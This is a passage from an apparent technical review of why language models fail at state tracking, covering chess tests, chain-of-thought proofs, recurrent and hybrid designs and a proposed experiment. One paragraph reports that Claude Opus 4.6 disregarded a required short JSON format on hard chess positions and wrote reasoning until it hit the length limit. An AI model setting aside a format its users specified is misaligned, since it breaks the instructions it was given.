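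Against an opponent that moved at random, models without special reasoning training lost 72% of their games in this way, compared with 24% for reasoning models. About 62% of the individual mistakes were replies that the software couldn't interpret as a command, and the other 38% were illegal moves. The benchmark therefore mostly measures failures to follow a simple procedure.

The results for several model families give some idea of the effect of size. For the GPT-4.1 models, we can infer the order of size only from their names.

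| Model | Games lost through invalid replies or too many steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 (671B) | 96% |

Larger models did better within each family, but the gain was small for Qwen2.5. DeepSeek V3 did much worse than Llama 3 70B, although it has almost ten times as many total parameters. How developers train a model to follow instructions seems to matter at least as much as its size.

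Some of these models could play better than their results suggested. DeepSeek R1 completed only 62% of its games. The researchers then had R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 Mini propose replies, which another GPT-4.1 model combined into a final answer. This combination completed every game and scored 63%, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 32% for R1 alone. Much of R1's trouble had been with the commands rather than with chess. Simplifying the procedure also raised the score of o4-mini at its low reasoning setting from 73% to 97%. In the simpler version, the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves, so the only command left was to make a move.

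Choosing from a list of legal moves is an even simpler test, because the model doesn't need to remember the game or know how pieces move. Most models in *ChessArena* chose a legal move at least 90% of the time, but the 8-billion-parameter Seed-Coder failed 41% of the time. After the same kind of chess training that Qwen3-8B received, Seed-Coder failed 0.5% of the time.

A model may obey a fixed instruction when the task is easy and ignore it when the task is hard. In the chess study with familiar and random positions, the prompt told models to return only a short answer in JSON, a standard data format. Claude Opus 4.6 instead began 201 of its 1,500 answers with written reasoning and reached the length limit. None of these answers concerned a common opening, and 200 concerned positions with randomly placed pieces. The experimenters had turned off Claude's separate reasoning mode, so it could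 work through a difficult position in writing only in the answer itself, and following the format made it harder to find a legal move as instructed.

The study counted these unfinished answers as illegal moves unless they contained a legal move. Excluding these answers lowers Claude's rate of illegal moves in random positions from 72% to 54%, although the excluded positions may have been harder than the rest.

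## Writing the state down, and recurrent designs

Working through hard chess positions in writing gave Claude more successive processing steps without adding parameters. A recurrent design also adds steps, by carrying a stored state from each token to the next. If either method fixes a failure in a model of the same size, a lack of parameters can't have been the main cause.

### How a written result gets back to layer 1

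Suppose a program starts with a = 4, b = 7 and c = 2, and a model writes out all three values after each line.

| Line of the program | Values the model reads | Values the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| swap a and b | a = 4, b = 7, c = 2 | a = 7, b = 4, c = 2 |
| swap b and c | a = 7, b = 4, c = 2 | a = 7, b = 2, c = 4 |
| swap a and b | a = 7, b = 2, c = 4 | a = 2, b = 7, c = 4 |

The model outputs the first "7" from its last layer and reads it back in at layer 1 on the next forward pass. To write each line, the model only has to find the latest values and the next command and apply one swap, so the hundredth line needs no more layers than the first.

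*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for circuits. At each written step, the transformer looks up the two inputs of one logic gate, computes the gate's output and writes it down. A circuit with T gates therefore takes about T steps, however many of its gates depend on one another. This covers circuit evaluation, for which there is probably no good way to merge steps inside the layers. It also explains an older finding that a model does no better when it writes a row of dots before answering. The dots add forward passes but don't carry any results back to layer 1.

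A model doesn't need to write out the whole state each time. If it writes only the new values of the variables that changed, it can find any variable's current value by looking up its latest mention. This turns a swap problem into an overwrite problem, which is much easier for a transformer.

### How many written steps it takes

A few written steps add very little. Li, Liu and colleagues proved that if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, a transformer of fixed depth still can't solve anything outside TC0, the class that already limits it without writing. Take an input of 1,000 tokens, whose logarithm is about 10, and suppose that each written token is either 0 or 1. There are only 1,024 possible notes of ten tokens. A circuit can test all of them at once, check which one the model would really have written, and use the answer that follows from it. This takes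 more gates but no more depth. With 1,000 written tokens there would be 2^1000 possible notes, and the trick no longer works. (The proof assumes a simple number format, and Li, Liu and colleagues leave open whether it holds for one closer to what real hardware uses.)

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved a looser limit for logarithmic steps, but they couldn't find a concrete problem where so few steps would help. Both papers show that a number of steps proportional to the input length, or roughly one written state per event, is enough to track any system with a finite number of states, including S5. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps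 that also grows as a fixed power of the length. They add that running a large model that many times is probably impractical. A 2026 overview of the field, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, still places essentially all transformers without written reasoning inside TC0 and says that those with unlimited written reasoning can carry out any computation.

These proofs again concern the best possible parameters, but training results agree with them. Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on S5 in several ways. One group learned to write the order after each rearrangement. Another group received the same intermediate orders as training targets but couldn't read them back as input. Only the models that wrote the steps solved the task well. Models that didn't write the steps were mostly about 20% accurate, the same as guessing one of five numbers. Since both groups had the same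 information to learn from, the difference must come from reading the results back. The gain was largest in models with few layers, as expected if writing the steps substitutes for depth.

### Summaries instead of a full record

Writing everything down fills the context, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. To free up space, the model can occasionally write a summary. The software then deletes everything else, and the model continues from the summary. Brösamle and Eckstein proved that with this method, the context length and model size can depend on how much memory a computation needs instead of how long it runs.

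For example, a calculation might take a million steps but never need more than a thousand memory cells. With ordinary written reasoning, the context must grow in proportion to the number of steps, and the depth and width of the construction in proportion to the logarithm of that number, about 20. With summaries, the context grows in proportion to the number of memory cells, and the depth and width in proportion to the logarithm of that number, about 10. The model writes roughly the same total number of tokens either way. The measure of memory includes the input, so summaries don't help with a prompt that is itself a list of a million swaps. They help most when a short problem takes many steps to work out.

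Sudoku is such a problem. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search, which fills in a cell, continues, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. Small models that used summaries of the search reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the full record failed once it passed a certain length. Larger models handled longer records, but summaries made the extra size unnecessary.

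This is some of the clearest evidence that size can make up for a poor method of tracking the state. But the training examples also showed the models what a good summary of a Sudoku contains. A general-purpose model has to select what to include without that guidance, and GPT-6 Astra's notes on unfamiliar games left out information it later needed.

### What goes wrong when a model writes out the state

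A *code world model* is a language model trained to predict what a program does as it runs. *Debugging code world models* examines one called CWM, from Meta's FAIR lab. As CWM works through a program, it copies each command and then writes the value of every variable, so it never has to track more than one update at a time. It predicts the output of short Python programs with 85% accuracy on CruxEval and 91% on a similar test.

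However, CWM's accuracy fell to zero on S5 programs of 64 commands or more, mainly because it copied commands incorrectly. In one example, the next command was "a, b, c = b, a, c", but CWM wrote "a, b, c = c, a, b" and worked out the result of that instead, which made every later state wrong too. When the experimenters supplied the correct command at each step, accuracy stayed at about 90%, even with 128 commands.

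If that figure counts whole programs, CWM gets at least 99.8% of single updates right. But according to one passage in *Debugging code world models*, the experimenters also restored the correct state after each command. If so, errors could not build up, and the result shows only that CWM is good at single updates. Either way, the update rule wasn't the main problem. CWM lost its place in a list that was in its context, an error that none of the theorems about depth predict.

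Programs that process text caused a different kind of failure. On 15 simple functions that change a string of characters, CWM was right 95% of the time on average. If errors were independent, it should have got about 79% of programs with five nested functions right, but it got only 25%. With numbers, lists and other kinds of data, it got every program of the same form right. The difference is probably because a model reads tokens instead of characters, and the same characters can belong to different tokens depending on what surrounds them. A comma may be its own token in one place and part of a longer token in another, so the model has trouble finding it. When the researchers rewrote the failed programs so that CWM wrote out each intermediate string, accuracy at five functions rose only from 25% to 28%.

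Written records can also get too long. Six of the 800 CruxEval programs produced records longer than CWM's limit of 32,000 tokens, and in another 17 the model lost count in a loop. Such limits matter much more on long problems. Writing out the full state after every line of a StateBench problem with 2,500 assignments and 17 variables would take 42,500 values, or more than 120,000 tokens at three tokens per value. Writing only what changed would take a small fraction of that, but the model would have to search further back for values that haven't changed recently.

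### Keeping the state in a program

A program can store the state outside the model. The model turns each event into a command, such as "move the knight from g1 to f3", and the program applies the update rule. The small model from Tufa Labs kept track of its games this way. The program doesn't lose information or miscopy commands, and it needs no extra tokens to hold a large state.

The model can still misread an event, and the program will then make the wrong update. If a model turns 99.9% of events into the right command, only 37% of texts with 1,000 events will be converted without a mistake. But these mistakes are easier to prevent than errors in tracking. If each event can be understood without knowing the current state, the model can read the events in any order and check each one twice. The program can also reject some mistakes, such as a chess move from an empty square, which gives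 the model a chance to reread the event.

The method also separates knowing a rule from applying it. A program with the right rules prevents the model from making an illegal move, however badly the model understands them. But if the model has to write the program, any rule it misunderstands will be wrong in the program too, and the number of parameters may matter a great deal at that stage.

### Why early state-space models were no stronger than transformers

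Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM apply a complicated function to the old state at every token, which is why they can't process a whole training text in parallel. Most newer designs use a *linear* update, in which the model multiplies the stored state by a table of numbers, called a matrix, and adds something new:

S_t = A_t S_(t−1) + B_t

Two such updates in a row have the same form as one:

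S_2 = (A_2 A_1) S_0 + (A_2 B_1 + B_2)

The combined update is no larger than the ones it replaces, so a computer can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, as with the swaps of the three cups. This makes parallel training possible again. The merging is built into the design, whereas a transformer has to learn it.

The first successful models of this type, called *state-space models*, were no better at tracking state because of this design. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that designs such as S4 and Mamba stay within TC0, just like transformers. In S4, the matrix A is the same at every token. In Mamba, it varies, but it only multiplies each stored number by its own factor. The order of such multiplications doesn't matter, and they can't move a value from one place in the store to another, as a swap requires. The 2024 paper also showed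 that a linear model can solve S5 if its matrix changes with the input and can mix the stored numbers, as Merrill, Li and colleagues explain in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026).

### Flipping and swapping with Gated DeltaNet

*Gated DeltaNet* is a linear design of this kind. In the form given in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, its update is

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

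S is the store, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The list of numbers k_t works like an address, and v_t is the content to write there. α_t is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make the whole store fade, but we can set it to 1 here. β_t determines how much of the old content at the address the model removes and how much of the new content it adds. If β_t is 0, nothing changes, and if it is 1, the new content replaces the old, as an overwrite problem requires.

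The update multiplies the old content at the address by 1 − β. This factor is an *eigenvalue* of the matrix, the amount by which the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in a certain direction. In the original design β was between 0 and 1, so the factor was too. The model could keep a value, fade it or erase it, but couldn't reverse its sign. Grazzi and colleagues (2025) let β go up to 2, which allows a factor of −1. This makes a light switch easy to track. The model stores 1 and multiplies it by −1 at every flip, so the value alternates between 1 and −1 for as long as the text continues.

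The same change makes swaps possible. Suppose the store holds x = 5 and y = 9, and the address points to the difference between them. The sum is 14 and the difference, x − y, is −4. With β = 2, the update reverses the difference and leaves the sum alone, so x = 9 and y = 5. With β = 1, it erases the difference, so both values become 7 and the store no longer contains any record of which was larger. A few swaps can produce any rearrangement of five objects, so a model that can swap values has the operations it needs for S5.

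Grazzi and colleagues also proved that without negative eigenvalues, a linear recurrent network can't solve the light-switch problem at every length. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* describes a Gated DeltaNet that solves the problem without negative eigenvalues. It can do so because it stores every number as a multiple of 1/25, and the rounding errors move its values back and forth between two settings.

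Trained networks also did better than the proof suggests. Even those without negative eigenvalues handled increment problems 250 times as long as any in their training, though the study doesn't show whether they used rounding. But on swap problems, models with negative eigenvalues stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length, while models without them got worse as soon as the problems were longer than those in training.

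### Hybrids on ordinary language tasks

A recurrent store has a fixed size, so it can't hold everything in a long text. Merrill, Li and colleagues gave small models a list of 0s and 1s and asked for one entry. With 128 entries, the recurrent network was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The transformer was nearly perfect, because attention gives it access to every entry in the list.

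*Hybrid* models alternate recurrent layers with attention. Merrill, Li and colleagues tested them on a task that needs both abilities. A program stores a list of bits, puts five positions into variables, and swaps the variables many times. The model must then give the bit at one of the positions. The hybrid was almost perfect at every length tested, while the transformer and the purely recurrent network got worse on longer problems. A hybrid without negative eigenvalues fell to 57% accuracy on the longest problems, close to chance.

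They then trained Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters, and compared it with the transformer Olmo 3 7B. The two are closely matched, except that three quarters of the hybrid's layers use Gated DeltaNet. The next table gives their scores in percent.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Code | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 66.2 | 70.0 |
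| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| 2025 AIME mathematics competition, after training to reason | 57.6 | 55.2 |

The hybrid reached the transformer's score on a broad knowledge test with 49% fewer training tokens. It also did better on long texts, and changing how it handled positions raised its RULER score at 64,000 tokens to 85.0.

Better state tracking probably doesn't explain most of these gains. Merrill, Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters and measured how well each predicted the answers to test questions (lower is better). The transformer scored 0.682, the hybrid with negative eigenvalues 0.669, and the hybrid without them 0.667. If swapping and flipping mattered much for ordinary text, removing the ability should have made the score worse. On StateBench's swap problems, the full hybrid did no better than chance,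 like the transformer. Small models trained on the task show that the hybrid's design can track swaps, but the full hybrid didn't learn to from general text. So a model with a better design still needs suitable training data, and so does a larger model.

The hybrid also fell somewhat behind the transformer on competition mathematics after it was trained to reason in writing, although it kept its lead on knowledge. The gap grew much wider after a later stage of training aimed at answers without long reasoning. The hybrid then scored 10.2% on the same competition, and the transformer scored 20.4%. Merrill, Li and colleagues suspect that the software contributed, along with the training examples, which suited the older model.

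Rounding also causes practical problems. Tiny numerical differences build up in a stored state as the model updates it thousands of times, and the hybrid's scores dropped sharply under some common software settings. Storing the state with more digits mostly solved this. A transformer is less exposed to the problem because it can go back to the original text instead of relying on a repeatedly updated value.

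### Running the same layers again

A *looped transformer* sends its values through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, which adds depth without adding parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal, in their work on depth, proved that a looped transformer can track any system with a finite number of states if the number of loops grows as the logarithm of the text's length. Their design repeats a block of eight layers, then applies nine final layers. For a million events it needs 20 loops, so it runs 169 layers of processing with the parameters of only 17.

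A loop can do more than a written token because it updates the values at every position in the text, while a written token adds only one position. Twenty loops are enough to merge a million events in pairs, but a transformer that writes twenty tokens is still limited to TC0. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes earlier proofs that looped transformers can do everything written reasoning can in the same number of steps, and strictly more when that number grows logarithmically with the input length.

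Mozer and colleagues nevertheless argue that looping doesn't allow a model to track state indefinitely. In each loop, the hardware processes all the tokens together, so the first layer of the first loop can't use the previous token's final result. A model with 30 layers that loops four times has 120 places for successive states, so if it applies events one at a time, it has no place for the 121st state. This doesn't contradict the proof, in which the model merges events and the number of loops grows with the text. The argument applies when the number of loops is fixed, or when the updates can't be merged. Mozer and colleagues also mention several methods that add loops to finished models with little or no further training, which may be a way to give existing models extra depth.

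### What recurrence costs in training

Linear recurrence requires very little extra computation. Olmo Hybrid processed training text slightly faster than Olmo 3 and needed less of it to reach the same results, so it used less computation overall. Merrill, Li and colleagues project from models of up to about a billion parameters that a 70-billion-parameter hybrid would need only about half as many tokens as a transformer. That is a long way to extrapolate, although their formula did closely predict the performance of the 7-billion-parameter hybrid.

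But *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that nonlinear recurrent networks can solve harder problems than linear ones can, such as circuit evaluation, if certain complexity classes are different, as most researchers believe. However, nonlinear networks can't process the text in parallel during training.

Such recurrence makes training much less parallel. With 32 layers and training texts of 8,000 tokens, an ordinary transformer goes through 32 successive stages, each covering all 8,000 tokens at once. If the last layer's result for each token has to reach the first layer before the next token starts, training takes 8,000 × 32 = 256,000 successive stages. Mozer and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this. Developers could train an ordinary transformer first and add recurrence only near the end, or the model could pass its state on once per sentence instead of once per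 token. With sentences of 20 tokens, the second method would take 12,800 stages, still 400 times as many as an ordinary transformer.

Written reasoning avoids much of this slowdown, which may help explain why developers have relied on it. When the training data include finished examples of reasoning, every intermediate state is already in the text, so the hardware can process them all in parallel. A hidden recurrent state isn't available until the model has computed it. This advantage disappears in reinforcement learning, where a model has to write its own reasoning one token at a time. There, recurrence can reduce the computing resources needed for writing. A Gated DeltaNet layer stores about one megabyte however long the text gets, while a full attention layer like those in Olmo 3 needs 512 megabytes for 32,000 tokens. Merrill, Li and colleagues estimate that generating the reasoning for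 one such training run, with up to 32,000 tokens per answer, would take about 74,000 hours of processor time with Olmo 3 and 59,000 with the hybrid, even when the hybrid uses slower settings to limit rounding errors.

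## Tests that would tell the explanations apart

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in depth, width and training at the same time, so a good test changes only one of them and sets out in advance which results would count against each explanation. The table lists such tests for the four main answers and for the possibility, raised by the Manhattan taxi model, that a model can hold the right state but fail to use it.

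| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Size decides | Errors fall as parameters increase, at every length and on rules never seen in training | Larger models improve only at familiar lengths or under familiar rules |
| Depth decides | Accuracy holds up to a length that grows steeply with layers and hardly with width, then collapses | Deep and shallow models of equal size fail at the same length |
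| Training decides | At a fixed size, changing the data or the training goal matters more than changing the size | New data help little, and a larger model with the old data does just as well |
| The state is present but misused | Probes find the right state when the model errs, and strengthening it repairs the answer | Probes find a wrong state, or strengthening the right one changes nothing |
| Writing replaces internal tracking | With written reasoning on, small and shallow models do about as well as large and deep ones | The gaps between models stay as wide as before |

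These are strict versions of the explanations, and people who hold one of them might accept a weaker version. Several can be true at once. For example, training might determine whether a model learns to merge events, while depth determines how many it can merge. Saying that one factor "matters more" than another also requires a common scale, because any factor looks important if experimenters change it enough. One fair comparison is between the effect of using ten times as many parameters and the effect of changing the data while keeping the number of training tokens the same. If changing the data helps more, it does so with about a tenth of the training compute.

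### What the shape of the error curve shows

At a constant 99% accuracy per step, the formula p^t gives a model a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. The logarithm of this chance falls in a straight line as the task gets longer, which gives a simple check for constant accuracy. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark in which models write long structured outputs, drew such lines from results at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and most models did worse at greater lengths than the lines predicted. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives a quicker check. With a constant error rate, the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time.

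A depth limit should produce a different curve, with accuracy staying high while the model has enough layers to cover the whole sequence, then dropping towards chance. But at least two other mechanisms produce a similar curve.

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models without tools on repetitive tasks. One task was to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet. Each letter can be converted without looking at the others, so there is no state to track. Even so, accuracy stayed high for short strings and then collapsed as the strings got longer. The constant-error formula failed on all 19 combinations of model and task, and the collapse came at lengths between 7 and 344. A formula in which the error rate per step grows with the length of the task fitted the results, but three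 other formulas fitted about as well, so the curves don't identify the cause.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve running out of layers. They suppose that attention gives each token in the text a slightly wrong weight. These errors add up as the text gets longer, and when the total crosses a threshold, a wrong token wins. With some further assumptions, accuracy at length c is

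a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r measures the noise, q is roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one, Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. When q is 2, this simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, though it failed completely in one. All three models reasoned in writing, which gets around the depth limit, so a plateau followed by a fall can't by itself be a sign of too few layers.

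The next table compares the four curves. The first three are set to reach 50% at 69 events, and the fourth is for a model whose layers can cover about 69 events. The curve for a growing error rate uses Hou and colleagues' formula with 3% growth per event, and the noise curve uses q = 2.

| Cause of failure | 10 events | 35 | 100 | 200 | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate of 1% | 90% | 70% | 37% | 13% | 22 |
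| Error rate that grows with length | 98% | 88% | 8% | 0% | 45 |
| Accumulated attention noise | 100% | 93% | 28% | 8% | 45 |
| Too few layers | near 100% | near 100% | guessing | guessing | about 69 |

The 80% check easily rules out a constant error rate, but it can't distinguish growing errors from noise. Real results are also less clear-cut because a model near its depth limit may fail on some sequences before others. There would be better evidence for a depth limit if adding layers let the model handle much longer sequences before its accuracy collapsed, adding width made little difference, and having the model write the state down prevented the collapse.

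### How a curve can mislead

Self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, can make a constant error rate look like a growing one. Suppose a model gets 99% of updates right until its first mistake and 90% afterwards. If each update is scored against the model's own previous answer, as in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, average accuracy falls from 99% on turn 1 to 94.5% on turn 70 and 91% on turn 200. With a correct history, this model would be just as accurate on turn 200 as on turn 1, so the decline comes from its earlier mistakes rather than the length of the task. Experimenters can test for self-conditioning by replacing the history with correct answers, or by measuring errors only in runs that have had no mistake so far.

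Counting only runs with no errors so far can distort the curve in the other direction. Imagine that half the problems have an error rate of 1% per step and the other half 10%. The average error rate on the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, the model has failed most of the hard problems, and the average error rate on the remaining problems is only 2.2%. The model seems to become more reliable as it goes, even though its error rate on each problem hasn't changed.

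*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves like METR's, which plot success against task length, can make errors seem to become rarer as a task goes on when the error rate within each task is really constant or even rising. Running every task more than once helps. If a model succeeds half the time, it might always solve the same half of the tasks, or it might have an even chance on each. Two runs of the same task would both succeed 50% of the time in the first case, but only 25% in the second.

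The same steps can also become harder when they belong to a longer task, a problem that repeated runs don't remove. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, a chain of 24 or 48 small calculations. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number from a list and added another. The first 24 steps were the same in both chains. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. In a later experiment, the error rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

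Most of this effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. In a further experiment, the gap was 9.5 percentage points: longer lists added 11.5 points and asking for more steps added 1.3, while a sentence Zhao added to some prompts reduced the gap by 3.3. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the gap on the first 48 steps of a 96-step chain was 31.5 points, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it. A researcher who saw only the final scores would blame the later steps for errors the model had already made in the early ones. To avoid this, Zhao proposes running the same problem at two lengths and comparing the results at a fixed point both versions share.

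### Studies that hold size or depth fixed

Two studies have compared deep, narrow transformers with shallow, wide ones of the same size, but neither measured state tracking. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, made the comparison at 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Deeper models were better at combining familiar elements in new ways, but the benefit of each additional layer shrank quickly. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a 36-layer model with a 9-layer one, each with 1.01 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The deeper model was consistently better.

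Other results favour width, or neither width nor depth. In *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025), models with 100,000 parameters were about equally accurate on graph problems whether they had one layer or ten. But if one layer is enough for a task, the task can't show what extra layers are good for. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) describes two-layer transformers trained on sequences of up to 12 symbols. Those with a width of 32 were close to guessing by length 50, while those with a width of 64 were perfect up to length 1,000. Two layers were evidently enough, so the narrower models failed for some reason other than a lack of depth.

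*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) contains the best example of a prediction made in advance. Its theory gives the number of layers a transformer needs for each of a series of increasingly hard string problems. Trained transformers with that many layers mostly reached 100% accuracy, even on strings up to twice as long as those in training.

Looped transformers, which reuse some of their layers, offer another way to separate depth from parameters. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) keeps the total at 20 successive layers but reuses some of them two, four or eight times, which cuts the parameters to about 61%, 41% and 31% of the original. If depth alone decided how well models track state, looped models should do almost as well as ordinary models of the same depth. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) suggests that they often do much worse, though its evidence is mixed. On an entity-tracking test, an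 ordinary small model scored 38.7 and its looped versions scored between 13.1 and 17.5. With a different training objective, one looped version beat the ordinary model by 28.7 to 22.9.

Each study of state tracking itself leaves something out. Merrill and Sabharwal varied depth and width separately on A5 but didn't hold the number of parameters constant. Walker and Lyons increased depth and width together. For models trained from scratch, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* compares several designs at only one size.

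### A worked experiment

The following experiment is a proposal that combines parts of these studies, and nobody appears to have run it as a whole. It uses four transformers:

| Parameters in the layers | 12 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| About 85 million | width 768 | width 384 |
| About 944 million | width 2,560 | width 1,280 |

The two models in each row have the same number of parameters by the formula 12Ld², so comparing them shows the effect of depth. Comparing the two models in each column shows the effect of size at a fixed depth, since the larger model gets all its extra parameters from width.

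Going beyond 48 layers would be risky at these sizes, because very deep and narrow models can be worse at predicting text in general. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports prediction errors for models with roughly 1.1 billion total parameters. The two larger shapes in the table had almost the same error, 2.847 with 12 layers and 2.839 with 48, but a model with 80 layers and a width of 1,024 had a higher error of 2.978. If an 80-layer model failed to track swaps, it might simply be because it was a poor language model. The prediction errors of the smaller pair also need to be compared, since a width of 384 is very narrow for 48 layers.

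Each model trains on ordinary text with one of two sets of short programs mixed in. Both sets use five variables and contain the same number of tokens, the same commands and the same range of program lengths. In the *everyday* set, most variables change at most once, so the model can usually answer from the starting values and a single line. In the *shuffled* set, each change applies to a randomly chosen variable, so this shortcut soon fails. Training each of the four models on each set five times, from different random starting points, takes 40 runs.

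Each program has two versions that match line by line, except that one uses swaps and the other uses overwrites. Training starts with short sequences and builds up to 512 commands, because Merrill and Sabharwal's models didn't learn when they started with long sequences. The tests use sequences of 32, 128 and 512 commands, which are within the training range, and 1,024 and 2,048, which are beyond it. A further test uses a new command that the prompt explains, such as one that moves three values in a circle.

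The long training sequences are important because short ones could make depth appear not to matter. By Merrill and Sabharwal's fit, a 12-layer model should manage about 55 rearrangements and a 48-layer model about 10,000, although the second figure is far outside the range they tested. If training stopped at 32 commands, both models could succeed up to that length and both might fail beyond it for lack of practice.

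Each model first answers directly, then repeats the tests with written reasoning. To prepare the models for this, some of the training programs show the state after every command.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The larger models make far fewer errors at both depths, at all lengths and with the new command | Size helps even without more layers |
| On swaps, the 12-layer models fail near 50 commands and the 48-layer ones last for hundreds, at both sizes | Depth sets the limit |
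| Deep models win by the same margin on overwrites as on swaps | Deep models are better in general, and the result isn't evidence of a depth limit |
| The smaller models with shuffled data beat the larger ones with everyday data | Training matters more than an elevenfold difference in size |
| All models succeed up to 512 commands and fail soon afterwards | They learned a method tied to the lengths they practised |
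| Gaps between models nearly vanish with written reasoning | The models differed in how many updates fit into one forward pass |
| Gaps remain with written reasoning | Some models are worse at single updates, or at finding and copying the right line |

If the deep models do better, the overwrite version is needed to interpret the result. Merging swaps takes more layers as the program gets longer, but finding a variable's latest value doesn't, so a depth limit should affect swaps far more than overwrites.

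Every model may fail to learn swaps well, as the transformers in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* did. That would count against the idea that size or depth is enough at this scale, but it wouldn't show which matters more. The experimenters would have to make the swaps easier to learn before they could compare the models.

Testing a looped model could strengthen a positive result. Running the widest model's 12 layers four times gives 48 layers of depth without adding parameters or reducing the width. If this model also stays accurate for hundreds of swaps, the ordinary 48-layer model's success can't be due to its narrower width.

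Probes can then show what happens inside the models that fail. For each wrong answer, the experimenters check whether a probe finds the right values of the five variables. If it does, they strengthen that signal and see whether the answer improves. They also need to make an equally large change in a random direction, because any disturbance might change an answer. Beckmann and colleagues used such controls with the taxi model and also tested the reverse. They weakened the position signal and added noise in cases where the model had represented its location correctly, and the model began to make illegal turns. Together, the two tests provide much more convincing evidence than an accurate probe alone.

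All of these models would have fewer than a billion parameters in their layers, and a trillion-parameter model might behave differently. A third row of models with about 10 billion parameters would show whether the pattern holds at that size, but it would cost far more than the other two rows together.

### Controls

Without the following controls, the same results could have quite different explanations:

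- **Several text formats.** The same swaps should appear as code, as spreadsheet instructions and as a story, or a larger model might win only because it understands the wording better.
- **Random legal sequences.** High scores on human chess games can hide a faulty update rule, so the tests need random legal moves. Randomness also has to extend to where the important lines appear. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) describes a task in which the answer follows the earlier appearance of a certain token. If the irrelevant stretches before and after it are equally long, the answer is always in the exact middle of the text. A transformer can then get every training example right by looking there.
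- **Invented rules.** Language models have read about chess, the Tower of Hanoi and the cup game. A rule made up for the test shows whether a model can apply what the prompt says, and not just what it remembers.
- **Matched lengths.** Random and human games should be equally long, because a difference in length can even reverse a ranking. In Walker and Lyons's tests, the largest Gated DeltaNet came second of four designs on random games cut to human lengths, with 98.7%, and last on the full games, with 61.2%.
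- **No tools.** If a model can run code, the experiment tests its programming instead of its tracking.
- **Fixed reasoning budgets.** If one model may write ten times as much as another, the comparison mixes tracking with the amount of computation. A limit that is too tight causes failures of its own on long problems, so experimenters should report how many answers reached it. In Zhao's tests of Qwen3-8B, at most two of every 800 runs did.
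- **Separate tuning.** The best training settings differ from model to model. *Index SLM Technical Report* found a lasting advantage from raising one setting, the peak learning rate, in an otherwise identical model. If all four transformers share the settings that suit one of them, the experiment may only show which model the settings fit.
- **Full-state scoring.** Legal moves are weak evidence that a model knows the position, and so is a correct answer about one variable. With five different values, a random guess at one variable is right 20% of the time, but a guess at the whole order is right less than 1% of the time.
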